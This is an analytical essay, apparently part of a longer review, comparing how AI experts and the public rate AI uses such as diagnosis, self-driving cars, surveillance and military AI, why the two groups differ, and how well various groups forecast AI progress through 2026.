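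Experts rated the benefit of AI that diagnoses disease and AI that decides on treatment about the same (54 and 55). The public rated the benefit at 32 for diagnosis but only 6 for treatment, and rated the risk more than twice as high for treatment. Overall, the public was mildly in favour of AI diagnosis and mildly against AI treatment decisions, while experts were clearly positive about both, though less so about treatment.

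The source of the disagreement also varies. For cars and aircraft, experts and the public are about 50 points apart on risk. Experts rate the risk to themselves as low, while the public rates it as fairly high. For hiring, the two groups see nearly the same risk but differ over whether AI would be useful. A developer trying to win over the public with safety statistics would therefore have a relevant argument for aircraft but not much of one for hiring.

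Driving is the only use of AI in the table that the public rated as more likely than experts did (69 against 60 on the likelihood scale). Germans expected self-driving cars to arrive but were lukewarm about them.

### Where experts are more negative than the public

Experts gave 19 of the 71 scenarios a lower value than the public did. Most of these are bad outcomes, such as criminals misusing AI, AI dividing society, or AI favouring certain groups of people. A few are deployments that governments and companies might choose.

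The widest gap of this kind is for AI that supervises people's behaviour in public, which experts rated at −51 and the public at −22. Experts were also more negative about AI that writes news independently (−39 against −23). For AI that prevents crime, the public was mildly positive (12) and experts were just below zero (−3). Experts thought this use slightly more useful than the public did, but also saw about twice as much personal risk in it. With about 25 expert ratings, only the gap for supervising public behaviour is clearly larger than chance could produce, so the other two are better read as part of a pattern than as separate findings.

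Experts thought public surveillance and AI-written news were more likely to arrive than the public did, so they don't seem to doubt that such systems will work. They presumably object to what the systems would do.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, reviewed earlier polls in *What does the public think about AI* and described a similar pattern within the public. People who understand more about AI are often more optimistic, but can be more worried about certain risks or uses. The public is also wary of surveillance. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), another review, reports scepticism about facial recognition. In the German data, both groups rated AI supervision of public behaviour negatively, and experts rated it lower than the public did.

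### Military AI

The clearest case of experts trusting an institution less than the public does is an old one. In summer 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against the company's part in Project Maven, a US Department of Defense computer vision project. In September and October 2019, 524 researchers answered a survey about how AI should be governed. All had recently had a paper accepted at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences.

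Some 58 per cent of the AI researchers surveyed strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control. Only 6 per cent strongly opposed work on military logistics. On a scale from 0 to 3, the researchers' average trust in the US military was 0.73, compared with 1.56 for the American public in a 2018 survey.

The conferences draw authors from many countries, so part of that difference might reflect how foreigners see the US military. A survey of AI professionals in the United States makes this less likely to be the full explanation. *Cool Projects or Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine*, a report on the survey from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that these professionals trusted the US military to develop AI less than the public did. They trusted the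 US government in general more than the public did, so their doubts were about the military in particular.

The researchers answered before the war in Ukraine and before ChatGPT, and their opinions may have changed since. More recent data are available on the public's opinions. Between January and March 2026, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 internet users in nine countries, including the United States and China, for *Beyond Killer Robots*. Participants rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). These were the averages for three of the countries:

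| Military use of AI | Germany | France | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding enemy supply routes in satellite images | 5.33 | 5.39 | 5.08 |
| Recommending safe evacuation routes | 5.10 | 5.08 | 4.94 |
| Controlling drones that jam enemy communications | 4.91 | 5.06 | 4.71 |
| Identifying possible targets for air strikes | 4.92 | 5.03 | 4.67 |
| Suggesting ways to attack during combat | 4.80 | 4.93 | 4.45 |
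| Destroying enemy units with no human involved | 4.15 | 4.42 | 3.89 |

The last use was the least popular in all nine countries, but its average rating fell below the middle of the scale only in the UK. (The paper at one point gives the midpoint as 3.5, but on a scale from 1 to 7 it is 4.) About a quarter of the Germans and British and a third of the French felt unable to judge the fully autonomous system and gave it no rating.

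The publics of all three countries agreed almost completely that machines should never decide over life and death without human control, with averages above 6 out of 7. Yet they rated a machine that does this as neither clearly appropriate nor clearly inappropriate. Jungherr and colleagues point out that their question about this machine described a *defence* system, and think people would have objected more to an attacking one. It may also matter that the question mentioned only enemy units and no civilians.

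Support for military AI was linked mainly to a good opinion of AI in general. Each extra point in people's ratings of AI's benefits to society, on a seven-point scale, was associated with 0.45 points more support across the six uses, compared with 0.17 points for each extra point of hawkishness. Opposition in principle to autonomous killing made little difference to support, except for the one use that involved it.

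AI researchers see more benefit in AI than the public does, so if they reasoned in the same way as the public, they should be more supportive of its military use. But in 2019 they trusted the military about half as much as the public had a year earlier. This would be expected if they judged an army's AI by their opinion of the army rather than their opinion of AI. Jungherr and colleagues surveyed no AI researchers, so we don't know whether the gap is still as large. Military use of AI is still contested, and they describe a public dispute in 2026 between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over the limits Anthropic wanted to place on military use of its models.

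### Legal disputes and other single uses

The German public's rating of −43 for AI that administers justice suggests firm rejection, but Germans responded more mildly to a more detailed question. For *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues, 2026), 488 Germans read a story in June 2025 in which a tenant and a landlord each consult an AI system about their rights. They fail to agree, and the case goes to court, where another AI system mediates without a human judge.

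Members of the public in this survey wrote down the risks and benefits they saw, then rated how far they agreed that the benefits outweighed the risks. On a scale from 1 to 5, the averages were slightly favourable and almost equal, at 3.29 for legal advice and 3.28 for mediation. The European Union's AI Act classes mediation of this kind as high-risk, but not advice to citizens.

Several things could explain why these Germans were so much less hostile. A rent dispute is less frightening than "justice", which may bring prison to mind. Writing about the benefits may also have made people notice some; they most often mentioned saving time and money and getting help with documents and procedures. The surveys also used different questions and different samples. Much of the public's hostility to a use of AI may depend on what people picture when a survey describes it in three or four words, and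 the same must be true of experts.

For both tasks, the risk participants mentioned most was that the AI would make mistakes. For mediation, the second most mentioned was the lack of a human element, and one respondent wrote that AI cannot grasp the "individual, emotional, and social aspects of a conflict". Participants who thought AI was fair were more willing to accept the risks. Neither their view of the German courts' fairness nor their self-rated knowledge of AI made a significant difference.

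Examples can also change what people say about AI as a whole. In September 2026, the polling company Morning Consult showed 1,522 US adults 65 real cases in which AI had helped someone. Scribner (2026) reports in *5 ways AI is winning over the skeptics* that the share who trusted AI rose from 41 to 55 per cent. The most persuasive cases included a fraud detector that caught suspicious transactions before any money left the account, and a program that spotted pancreatic cancer on scans up to three years before diagnosis.

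Every example was a success, so the poll shows how people respond to good news immediately after reading it. A list of 65 failures might have lowered trust just as much. But the result suggests that many people who say they distrust AI are not thinking about fraud alerts or cancer scans.

### Which values should come first

People can also disagree about what a particular AI deployment should be good at. Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022), in *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, asked three groups in the United States about this: a sample matched to the census (516 people), crowdworkers (607) and AI practitioners (140). Most of the practitioners had responded to a call on Twitter. These counts exclude people who failed attention checks.

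All participants first chose the five most important of 12 values for AI systems. Among the public, 76 per cent chose safety, the most popular value, and more than 60 per cent chose performance, privacy and accountability. Crowdworkers mostly agreed with the public. Practitioners were less likely to choose safety or performance and more likely to choose fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity.

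The participants then rated how important particular values were in four uses of AI: a clinic predicting disease, a bank predicting loan repayment, a marketing company matching advertisements to viewers, and a streaming service recommending films. On average, practitioners gave lower ratings than the public, especially for privacy, safety and performance, but most people in every group thought the values were important.

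Ratings depended more on how the AI was used than on whether the rater was a practitioner. With other characteristics held constant, being a practitioner lowered the rated importance of fairness by 0.057, while moving from bank loans to film recommendations lowered it by 0.18, about three times as much. For accountability, the drops were 0.10 and 0.18. Jakesch and colleagues estimated one practitioner effect for all four uses combined, so these figures can't show whether practitioners and the public are further apart over medicine than over films.

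Jakesch and colleagues also asked what developers should do when two values conflict. Majorities in all three groups put privacy ahead of performance and safety ahead of both autonomy and transparency. The public split almost evenly between fairness and performance, and practitioners leaned further towards fairness. Participants' choice between these two also depended on the use. They preferred performance in the clinic and on the streaming service, and fairness at the bank and in marketing.

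These practitioners put less emphasis on performance than the public did, which counts against the view that experts care only about whether the technology works. They also leaned more to the political left, which explains some of their interest in fairness. Because the sample was recruited on Twitter, it may have over-represented people who enjoy debating AI ethics.

### Technology, stakes or operator

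The gap between experts and the public can differ widely even among uses of AI that rely on similar software. Experts are about 45 points more positive than the public about self-driving cars and about diagnosis from scans, but 29 points more negative about the surveillance of streets, although all three can depend on programs that recognise what is in an image.

The stakes do not explain the gap much better. Mistakes in diagnosis, aviation and warfare can all kill people, yet the gap is around 50 points for aircraft and perhaps zero for warfare. The gap can also be wide when the stakes are low. Experts and the public are 42 points apart on how useful it would be for AI to create valuable works of art, almost twice as far apart as on diagnosis. Loakman and Lin found a similar divide, with 74 per cent of the public and 32 per cent of practitioners strongly rejecting the idea that AI can be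 creative.

Grouping the German deployments by what they do to people gives a clearer order. Combining several scenarios also reduces chance variation in the expert ratings.

| Average value rating | Experts | Public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment, diagnosis, cars, aircraft | 48 | −1 | 49 |
| Justice, hiring, politics, loans | −20 | −43 | 23 |
| Surveillance in public and in private life, crime prevention, news, control of the messages people receive | −40 | −25 | −15 |

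In the top row, AI provides a service to the person affected, such as medical care or transport. In the middle row, it makes a decision about someone on behalf of a court, an employer, a government or a bank. In the bottom row, it monitors people or controls what they read. Experts are far more favourable than the public when AI works for the individual, and less favourable when it gives somebody else power over them. The scenarios were grouped this way after the results were known, so the pattern could be noise and needs testing on new data, but the military survey of 2019 points the same way.

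Who operates the system explains part of this, though probably not all of it. The researchers surveyed in 2019 distrusted the US military but made few strong objections to working on its logistics, so a system's purpose mattered to them even when the operator stayed the same. Among the public, confidence in the German courts was not clearly linked to whether people would accept AI mediation. Pew also found experts about as doubtful of AI companies as the public was, so experts are not more suspicious of every powerful organisation.

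Experts may instead be more confident than the public wherever performance can be measured, whoever runs the system, and these surveys cannot rule that out. Crashes and missed tumours can be counted, whereas people disagree about what counts as a just sentence or a good political decision. Brauner and colleagues did not name an operator in their scenarios, so each participant had to imagine one. To separate the explanations, a survey would have to describe one system, such as a camera that recognises faces, and tell some participants that a hospital uses it to find missing patients and others that the police use it to follow a demonstration.

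## Why the two groups differ

Who operates a system may help to explain why experts and the public disagree more about some uses of AI than others, but not why they disagree at all. Many people assume that the public would agree with experts if it knew more about AI. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) asked 301 people online whether those who know more about AI want to use it more or less. About 64 per cent answered "more" and 17 per cent "less". They also asked 36 senior executives at a European insurance company which customers they would aim new AI products at, and all 36 chose those who know more about AI.

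If experts and the public differ because the public knows less about AI, the best-informed members of the public should hold views closest to the experts'. Surveys of the general public can test this, because respondents know different amounts about AI but mostly do not work on it.

### Testing what the public knows

In six studies, Tully and colleagues tested people's knowledge of AI with 17 or 25 multiple-choice questions and measured how inclined they were to use it. People who scored lower were usually more inclined to use AI.

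| Participants | Question | Effect of one more correct answer on receptivity |
|---|---|---|
| 234 students | Would you use a chatbot for written assignments? (1–5) | −0.05 |
| 401 online workers | How often have you used five kinds of AI tool? (1–5) | −0.09 |
| 1,006 US adults | Would you prefer AI or a person for five tasks? (1–7) | −0.10 |
| 1,000 online participants | General questions, such as whether AI products make life easier (1–7) | −0.04 |
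| 1,099 online workers | Would you prefer AI or a person for 26 tasks? (1–7) | −0.05 |
| 1,006 members of a consumer panel | AI or a person for tasks that need human qualities? (1–7) | −0.12 |
| | AI or a person for tasks that do not? (1–7) | +0.08 |

These effects are modest. Scores in the sample of US adults typically varied by 4.6 questions either side of the average, and a difference of that size went with a drop of about half a point on the seven-point scale. Going by the published test statistics, AI literacy accounted for about 10 per cent of the variation in these people's preferences. It accounted for only 0.5 per cent of the variation in answers to the general questions, which most resemble those in the surveys of experts.

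Tully and colleagues also compared 27 countries. In countries with twice the AI skills score, the share of people who gave favourable answers about AI was on average about six percentage points lower, or a little under four points lower after adjusting for income, schooling and life expectancy. But the score counts AI job titles, coursework and programming activity, so a country with many AI engineers can score high even if most of its public knows little about AI.

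The paper's explanation for the pattern is that AI seems magical to people who don't understand it. Someone who can't see how a program could write a funny story without a sense of humour may feel awe and want to use it. People who scored lower agreed more with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry". But by the paper's estimate, this feeling of magic accounted for only 0.01 to 0.03 of the 0.10 link among the US adults.

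The consumer panel provided a better test. Some members considered tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as writing an opinionated editorial. The rest considered tasks from the same fields that don't, such as checking a news outlet's sources. People who knew more about AI were more receptive to its use for the second kind of task, where AI should not seem very magical even to people who know little about it.

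### Challenges to the finding

In *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth*, Inouzhe Valdes (2026) reanalysed the data on the five kinds of tool. About two-thirds of the participants had used a writing assistant such as ChatGPT in the previous six months. The other tools were image generators, productivity tools, website design services and health apps, and 65 to 78 per cent of participants had not used them.

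For these less familiar tools, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI literacy was associated with about a third lower odds of having used one. The link was weaker for writing assistants, and its statistical significance depended on which other characteristics the analysis controlled for. People with lower AI literacy had tried more kinds of AI product, but they may not have used chatbots more than other people did.

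Careless answering could produce a similar pattern. People who click through a questionnaire without reading it do badly on a knowledge test and choose "never" less often than honest non-users do. The average answer about the five tools was about 1.8 on a scale from 1 to 5, so careless participants would look like keen users who knew little about AI. However, they should also do badly on a general knowledge test, and the link between low AI knowledge and greater use remained when Tully and colleagues controlled for scores on such a test. In most of their studies, Tully and colleagues also screened out people who failed attention checks.

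Surveys in which people rate their own knowledge tend to find the opposite. In *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026), a survey of 934 people, those who rated their AI literacy higher also trusted generative AI much more (a standardised coefficient of 0.69, where 0 would mean no relation). But self-ratings mix knowledge with confidence. In *A double-edged impact of AI literacy on consumers' willingness*, for example, participants rated how far they agreed with the statement "I can evaluate the pros and cons of using artificial intelligence", and an enthusiast could agree strongly without ever having heard of training data.

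Other evidence casts doubt on the idea that knowledge of AI increases trust in it. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) reports that a Danish index of AI literacy had risen to 0.56 by late 2025 while the matching index of trust stayed at 0.41. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) describes a study of medical AI in which trust was higher among people with more general digital skills but lower among those who knew more about AI.

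The public is also better informed about AI's failings than the assumption implies. *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) found that 74 per cent of US adults agreed that AI might be wrong even when it gives a definitive answer. Only 9 per cent thought that connecting it to the internet would stop it from making things up.

Education, a rough stand-in for knowledge, is related to how much benefit people see in AI, but hardly at all to how much risk they see. In the same survey, 28 per cent of people with a four-year degree thought AI would be highly beneficial to society, compared with 21 per cent of those who had not gone beyond high school. In both groups, 48 per cent thought it highly risky. The well educated therefore resemble AI experts, who also differ from the public more over benefits than harms. But the seven-point gap is small compared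 with those in Pew's survey.

### How experts can be enthusiastic when informed lay users are not

Wanting to use AI for a task is different from having a high opinion of it. When Tully and colleagues asked about AI's capabilities, including driving a car and flying a plane, people who scored higher on the test rated those capabilities higher. They also feared AI's effect on humanity less and considered its use more ethical. On these questions, the informed members of the public were more like the experts, though they were slightly less inclined to use AI themselves.

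The type of task also matters. Experts are much more favourable than the public towards AI that drives, flies aircraft or diagnoses disease. People may think these tasks, like checking sources, depend less on human qualities than writing an editorial does. Art does not fit this explanation. Creating art seems to need human qualities, so the theory about magic predicts that experts will be unenthusiastic about AI that does it. But in the German survey by Brauner and colleagues, experts saw far more benefit in AI that creates art than the public did.

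The people who took these tests also knew much less than AI researchers do, so a trend among people who can answer 10 or 15 basic questions may not continue among researchers. Experts also differ from the public in their jobs, incomes and education as well as their knowledge, and any of these differences could make them more enthusiastic.

### Different ideas of what a risk is

Experts and lay people may also mean different things by "risky". In the late 1970s and the 1980s, the psychologists Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein compared how the two groups judged hazards such as nuclear power, in what became known as the psychometric approach to risk. Experts' ratings mostly followed the number of deaths a hazard caused each year. Lay people also considered whether a hazard was dreadful, unfamiliar or beyond their control. If AI is similar, experts and the public could agree on how often driverless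 cars crash and still disagree about how risky they are.

Surveys of toxicologists and the public show how such a difference can arise. In *Intuitive Toxicology*, Neil, Malmfors and Slovic questioned 170 members of the US Society of Toxicology and 262 residents of Portland, Oregon. Toxicologists see any substance as harmful in a large enough dose and almost none as harmful in a tiny one, whereas many of the residents thought of chemicals as either safe or dangerous. Fewer than half of the residents recognised that exposure to a cancer-causing chemical does not make a person likely to get cancer.

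AI experts and the public may react differently to learning that an AI system makes errors. An engineer who learns that a program misses fractures may want to know how many, while a patient may conclude that the program can't be trusted. No survey described so far has tested for this difference.

Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, gave other likely reasons for the public's unease in a September 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin. When Pew asked people about the risks of AI, many named the films *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Yam also said that people chose to use the internet and smartphones, but often can't tell when they are dealing with AI. This fits the older finding that people dislike hazards they can't control. But experts want control too. McClain and colleagues found that 57 per cent of experts and 55 per cent of the public wanted more say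 over how AI is used in their own lives.

The German data suggest that both groups lower their ratings of risky AI uses by about the same amount, which makes it less likely that they think about risk differently. They still might, because each person decided what "risk" meant before choosing a number.

*Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) reviewed the nine studies that had compared how experts and the public judge risk. It found little evidence that experts judge risks differently or more accurately. The early studies had flawed methods, and the later ones did not separate expertise from social and demographic characteristics that also affect how people see risk.

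The evidence on accuracy was especially limited. Wright, Bolger and Rowe report in *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgements* that only one earlier study had checked both groups' estimates against actual deaths. The experts' estimates were closer to the true figures, but the study included only 15 experts, from a mixture of fields.

Rowe and Wright's criticism also applies to surveys about AI. Pew's experts are mostly men and mostly work or study at universities, so a simple comparison with the public mixes the effects of sex and education with those of expertise. Experts may also judge risks differently from the public without judging them better. In their review *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, Wright, Bolger and Rowe conclude that experts often estimate probabilities badly when they have little relevant data or never learn how their predictions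 turned out. A researcher can check within a week whether a program read an X-ray correctly, but must wait 20 years to check a forecast about AI's effect on the country.

### Employers and self-interest

AI experts may like AI because their careers depend on it, or they may have chosen those careers because they liked it. Surveys of toxicologists are useful here because they separated respondents by employer. The respondents judged whether evidence that a chemical causes cancer in animals makes it reasonably certain that the chemical will cause cancer in humans. In *Intuitive Toxicology II*, Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues report the answers from the United States and from their own 1993 survey of 150 Canadian toxicologists.

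| Toxicologists who agreed (%) | Industry | Universities | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22 | 49 | 53 |
| Canada | 42 | 58 | 56 |

The Canadians also rated a more general statement, that an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's. Between 68 and 72 per cent of each group agreed. Toxicologists in industry were generally as willing as the rest to trust animal tests, but they were less willing when a test found cancer.

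This difference could reflect self-interest, and Neil and colleagues call it an "affiliation bias". Slovic and colleagues are more cautious. Each Canadian group had only 37 to 60 people, so the 16-point difference between industry and universities could, on its own, be due to chance, although it is in the same direction as the American result. Toxicologists in industry also had more experience of testing products and working with human subjects, while academics did more laboratory research. Experience might have taught those in industry to discount animal tests, or people who already considered chemicals safe might have been more willing to work there. *Evaluating chemical risks*, a British survey, again found that toxicologists in industry had more favourable attitudes to chemicals than academics did.

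McClain and colleagues found a similar split among AI experts. Sixty per cent of those at universities had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 per cent of those at companies. The two groups had about the same confidence in the government, so company experts were not simply more trusting in general. They may be loyal to their employers, but they may also have seen safeguards that outsiders don't know about.

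Working for a company cannot explain most of the gap between experts and the public, however. About two-thirds of Pew's experts worked at colleges or universities, and this group distrusted companies about as much as the public did (60 per cent against 59). Of all Pew's experts, 56 per cent expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 17 per cent of the public. Even if every expert outside the universities expected a positive effect, about a third of those inside must have expected one too, which is about twice the public's share. Company employment could explain even less of the gap in the University College London (UCL) survey, where 77 per cent of the researchers worked at universities or research organisations. Even if all the others thought AI's benefits at least balanced its risks, 83 per cent of the academics must have thought so too, compared with 57 per cent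 of the UK public.

Academics can benefit from AI too, since public excitement about it brings grants, students and status. Many of the students in Pew's sample presumably hope for jobs at AI companies. Self-interest in this wider sense could still explain much of the gap. The experts' hopes for themselves may also be accurate. If AI turns out to be good for most AI researchers and bad for most illustrators, both groups could be right about their own future and wrong only if they assumed everyone else would share it.

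The benefits people expect from AI seem to affect whether they support it. In *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance*, O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023) surveyed 3,524 US adults and 425 students who had just finished a postgraduate AI course. People who saw more benefit in AI, for themselves or for society, were more willing to see it used, but their views on how to govern it did not depend on how much benefit they saw. The students supported its use more than the public did.

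The course may have persuaded the students, but 94 per cent already had degrees in technical subjects, and nearly as many worked or had worked in a scientific or technical field. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues surveyed them only at the end of the course, so the results cannot show how much of their support predated it.

### Men and women

Both the AI surveys and the chemical surveys found that women were more cautious than men, among experts as well as the public.

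| Pew, 2024 (%) | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Experts who expect AI to have a positive effect on the US | 63 | 36 |
| Public who expect this | 22 | 12 |
| Experts who are more excited than concerned | 53 | 30 |
| Experts who expect AI to benefit them personally | 81 | 64 |

As the reweighting of Pew's figures showed, the large share of men among its experts explains only a small part of the gap between the experts and the public. Even the female experts were more hopeful than men in the general public.

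Knowledge is a harder explanation to apply to the gap among experts. Male and female AI researchers were 27 points apart, compared with 10 for men and women in the public, although they have presumably had similar training. They may work in different areas, since the conferences Pew sampled from ranged from machine learning to ethics and identity. Women may also expect AI to serve them less well. Three-quarters of the experts thought that AI's designers took reasonable account of men's views, but 44 per cent said the same of women's.

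The Canadian toxicologists also differed in this way, despite their expertise. Slovic and colleagues showed them a summary of four animal studies of one chemical and asked how strong the evidence of cancer was in each. Only 6 per cent agreed with an official US panel on all four. Women tended to see stronger evidence of cancer than men did, and toxicologists who considered nuclear power a high risk to society tended to see stronger evidence than those who did not. The chemical had nothing to do with nuclear power, so the toxicologists' general outlook seems to have affected their technical judgment.

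People's general outlook is also related to their opinions of AI. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found that individualism, support for equality, dislike of risk and scepticism about technology all helped predict people's attitudes. In *Trust, experience, and innovation*, Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025) linked Americans' concern about AI to their trust in science, their views on precaution and their experience of chatbots. If people with certain values are more likely to go into AI, they may disagree with the public about it even before they study it.

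### Distance from the work

These explanations treat experts as a single group with more knowledge, more to gain or different values. In *The Certainty Trough*, the sociologist MacKenzie (1998) argues that the people most certain about a technology are those one step removed from making it, such as managers who are committed to it but rely on others' test results. The people who make it know its weaknesses and have doubts, and people far away from it are also uncertain. The trough is the dip in the middle of a graph of uncertainty against distance from the technology.

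According to MacKenzie's theory, a manager who sells hospitals a program for reading X-rays will be more confident in it than the engineer who trained it or a patient. The engineer might know that the training data contained few children, while the manager has seen an accuracy figure of 95 per cent and the patient has seen a news story.

The expert surveys do not test this theory, because they group together people at different distances from the building of AI. Pew counted as experts both people who build models and people who speak at conferences about using them in business. Its company experts had more confidence in companies than its academics did. This does not clearly contradict the theory, even if most of the building happens at companies, because the question was about responsibility rather than how well a system works, and some of the company experts may have been managers.

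Heavy users of AI may also misjudge how far to trust it. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* concludes from other research that novices tend to reject AI, people with moderate AI literacy judge it best, and those who use it most may rely on it too much. Even frequent users of a chatbot may not know which tests it failed before its release.

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* reports that people who have used a particular kind of AI tend to view it more favourably, but that familiarity with the task it automates may reduce support. A radiologist may therefore doubt the X-ray program for reasons that neither the engineer nor the manager has thought of.

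### How to separate the explanations

The evidence is strongest against the idea that people become more favourable to AI in general as they learn more about it. Knowledge may still explain the narrower difference in what the two groups think AI can do. Sex and company employment are linked to experts' opinions, but neither can explain most of the gap. Selection and self-interest in the wider sense could therefore explain a large part of it, but existing surveys can't separate the two. Different ideas of risk may affect trust in particular uses, and the certainty trough hasn't yet been tested on AI.

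A single survey of experts and the public, however large, could not show why the two groups differ, because knowledge, selection and self-interest all predict that experts will be more favourable. These explanations make different predictions about when experts became more favourable, so a better study would follow several thousand students from before they choose their courses until a few years into their careers.

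| If the main cause is… | Before any AI training, future experts are… | During an AI course, they become… | After starting a job in AI, they become… |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Like other students | More favourable | More favourable only if they learn more |
| Selection | Already more favourable | No more favourable | No more favourable |
| Self-interest | Like other students | More favourable only if they expect a career in AI | More favourable, especially to their employer |

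Students who apply for an AI course are probably keener on AI than those who don't. If a course has more applicants than places, the university could choose among suitable applicants by lottery. The winners and losers of the lottery would then start out equally keen on average, and any later difference in their opinions would be due to the course or to what it led to. The effect of working at an AI company would be harder to isolate, because nobody can assign careers by lottery. Measuring graduates' opinions before they applied for jobs would at least show whether those who later joined AI companies were already more favourable to AI.

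The questions would have to separate beliefs from values. Students could first estimate how many fractures in a hundred a particular program misses, a figure researchers can check. They would then learn the true figure and decide whether a hospital should use the program. Any remaining disagreement would probably come from their values or their ideas of risk. To test the certainty trough, researchers could ask the same questions of the program's engineers, its sales staff, the radiologists who use it and their patients.

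## Whose confidence has matched what AI systems went on to do

Some of the beliefs that divide experts from the public are forecasts, and enough of these can now be checked against events. Some forecasts are about what AI will be able to do by a given date, such as reach a certain score on a mathematics test. Others are about how well a particular deployment works, such as whether a coding tool saves its users time. Someone who is good at one kind of forecast can be poor at the other.

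Forecasters are calibrated if the things they call 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time. It takes many forecasts to establish this. One surprise proves little, since events with a 7 per cent chance should still happen about one time in 14.

### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Almost everyone had expected slower progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated it most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Anyone who assumed that what these leaders promised within six months would take six to 18 months would have done well.

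| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, at the end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, at the end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, at the end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
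| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| When AI will solve an important open mathematical problem | Median AI researcher: about 2054 | Hundreds solved by October 2026 |

Todd's own forecasts in the first two rows were higher than most people's, so the typical expert's were further off. The last row comes from a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Its question used the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, as an example. The median researcher expected a wait of nearly 30 years, and Todd's own estimate was a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

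Part of the error came from expecting scores to rise by a fixed number of points. Scores on these tests tend to grow by multiplication, so a rise from 2 to 4 per cent represents about as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20. A forecaster who sees the first rise and expects 6 per cent next will be much too low. Todd admits that he made this mistake and also guessed halfway between the slower trend before 2024 and the faster one after it.

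The second admission makes the scoring a weaker test of who forecasts best, because nearly all the questions in the table depended on whether the faster trend would last. It did, so anyone who had doubted it got several answers wrong for the same reason, and six such misses are little more evidence of poor forecasting than one. Todd is also not a neutral judge. He argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, although he reports his own misses alongside everyone else's.

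On the economy, most forecasters did well. They expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and there has been none.

### Knowledge or optimism

Someone who knew nothing about AI but assumed it would improve very fast would also have beaten the superforecasters over these 18 months. The experts may therefore have done better because they knew more, or because they tend to be optimistic about AI and progress happened to be fast in this period.

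A few forecasters were too optimistic even for this period. In 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes human researchers within about two years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario and found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace they predicted, an estimate they later raised to about 75 per cent. At those rates, what they expected to take a year took 16 to 18 months. But the scenario underestimated how much AI companies would earn. It predicted that the largest would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

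These authors and the median conference researcher would both count as AI experts, but these authors expected somewhat too much of AI, while the median researcher expected far too little. A simple habit of optimism therefore doesn't explain the researchers' forecasts. The record supports the narrower claim that people who worked on AI were more often right that it would improve quickly, though many of them still had little idea how quickly.

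### Agreement about today, disagreement about 2030

In August 2026, Anthropic asked 10,980 US adults and 1,334 of its own staff mostly the same questions. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) report in *The AI expectations gap* that 91 per cent of the staff and 39 per cent of the public expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by then, compared with 5 per cent of US workers.

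The two groups had similar opinions of what AI could already do. People in the survey estimated when AI would match a skilled professional at each of eight tasks, from everyday emails to Nobel-level discoveries, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary. In Pew's 2024 survey, by contrast, experts and the public disagreed widely about whether AI could already drive better than professionals. Perhaps two more years of using chatbots brought opinions together, or perhaps people find it easier to judge an email than a driverless car they have never sat in.

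Morning Consult surveyed the public through an online panel that people had signed up for, and weighted the sample to match the adult population. The staff worked in every department, so they included people who do not build AI. Members of the public could also answer "don't know", and the analysis left out those who did, 12 to 21 per cent depending on the question. If a share in that range answered "don't know" about the Nobel-level discovery, the 39 per cent who expected one would be 31 to 34 per cent of everybody asked. When Morning Consult repeated the survey in September with 7,613 adults, the 39 per cent had risen to 44.

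The staff have a stake in their answer, since their jobs depend on AI succeeding, and many of them presumably joined the company because they already expected it to. Their employer, which published the results, also gains if customers and investors expect rapid progress. But the staff use new models before anyone else. If the pattern that Todd found continues, their forecast will be more accurate than the public's but may still put the date too early.

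Values seem to play little part in this disagreement. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. When Sacher and colleagues put each person's answers into an economic model, the median staff member's answers implied US economic growth of 17.1 per cent in 2030, and the median US adult's implied 5.4 per cent, which is still about twice the usual rate.

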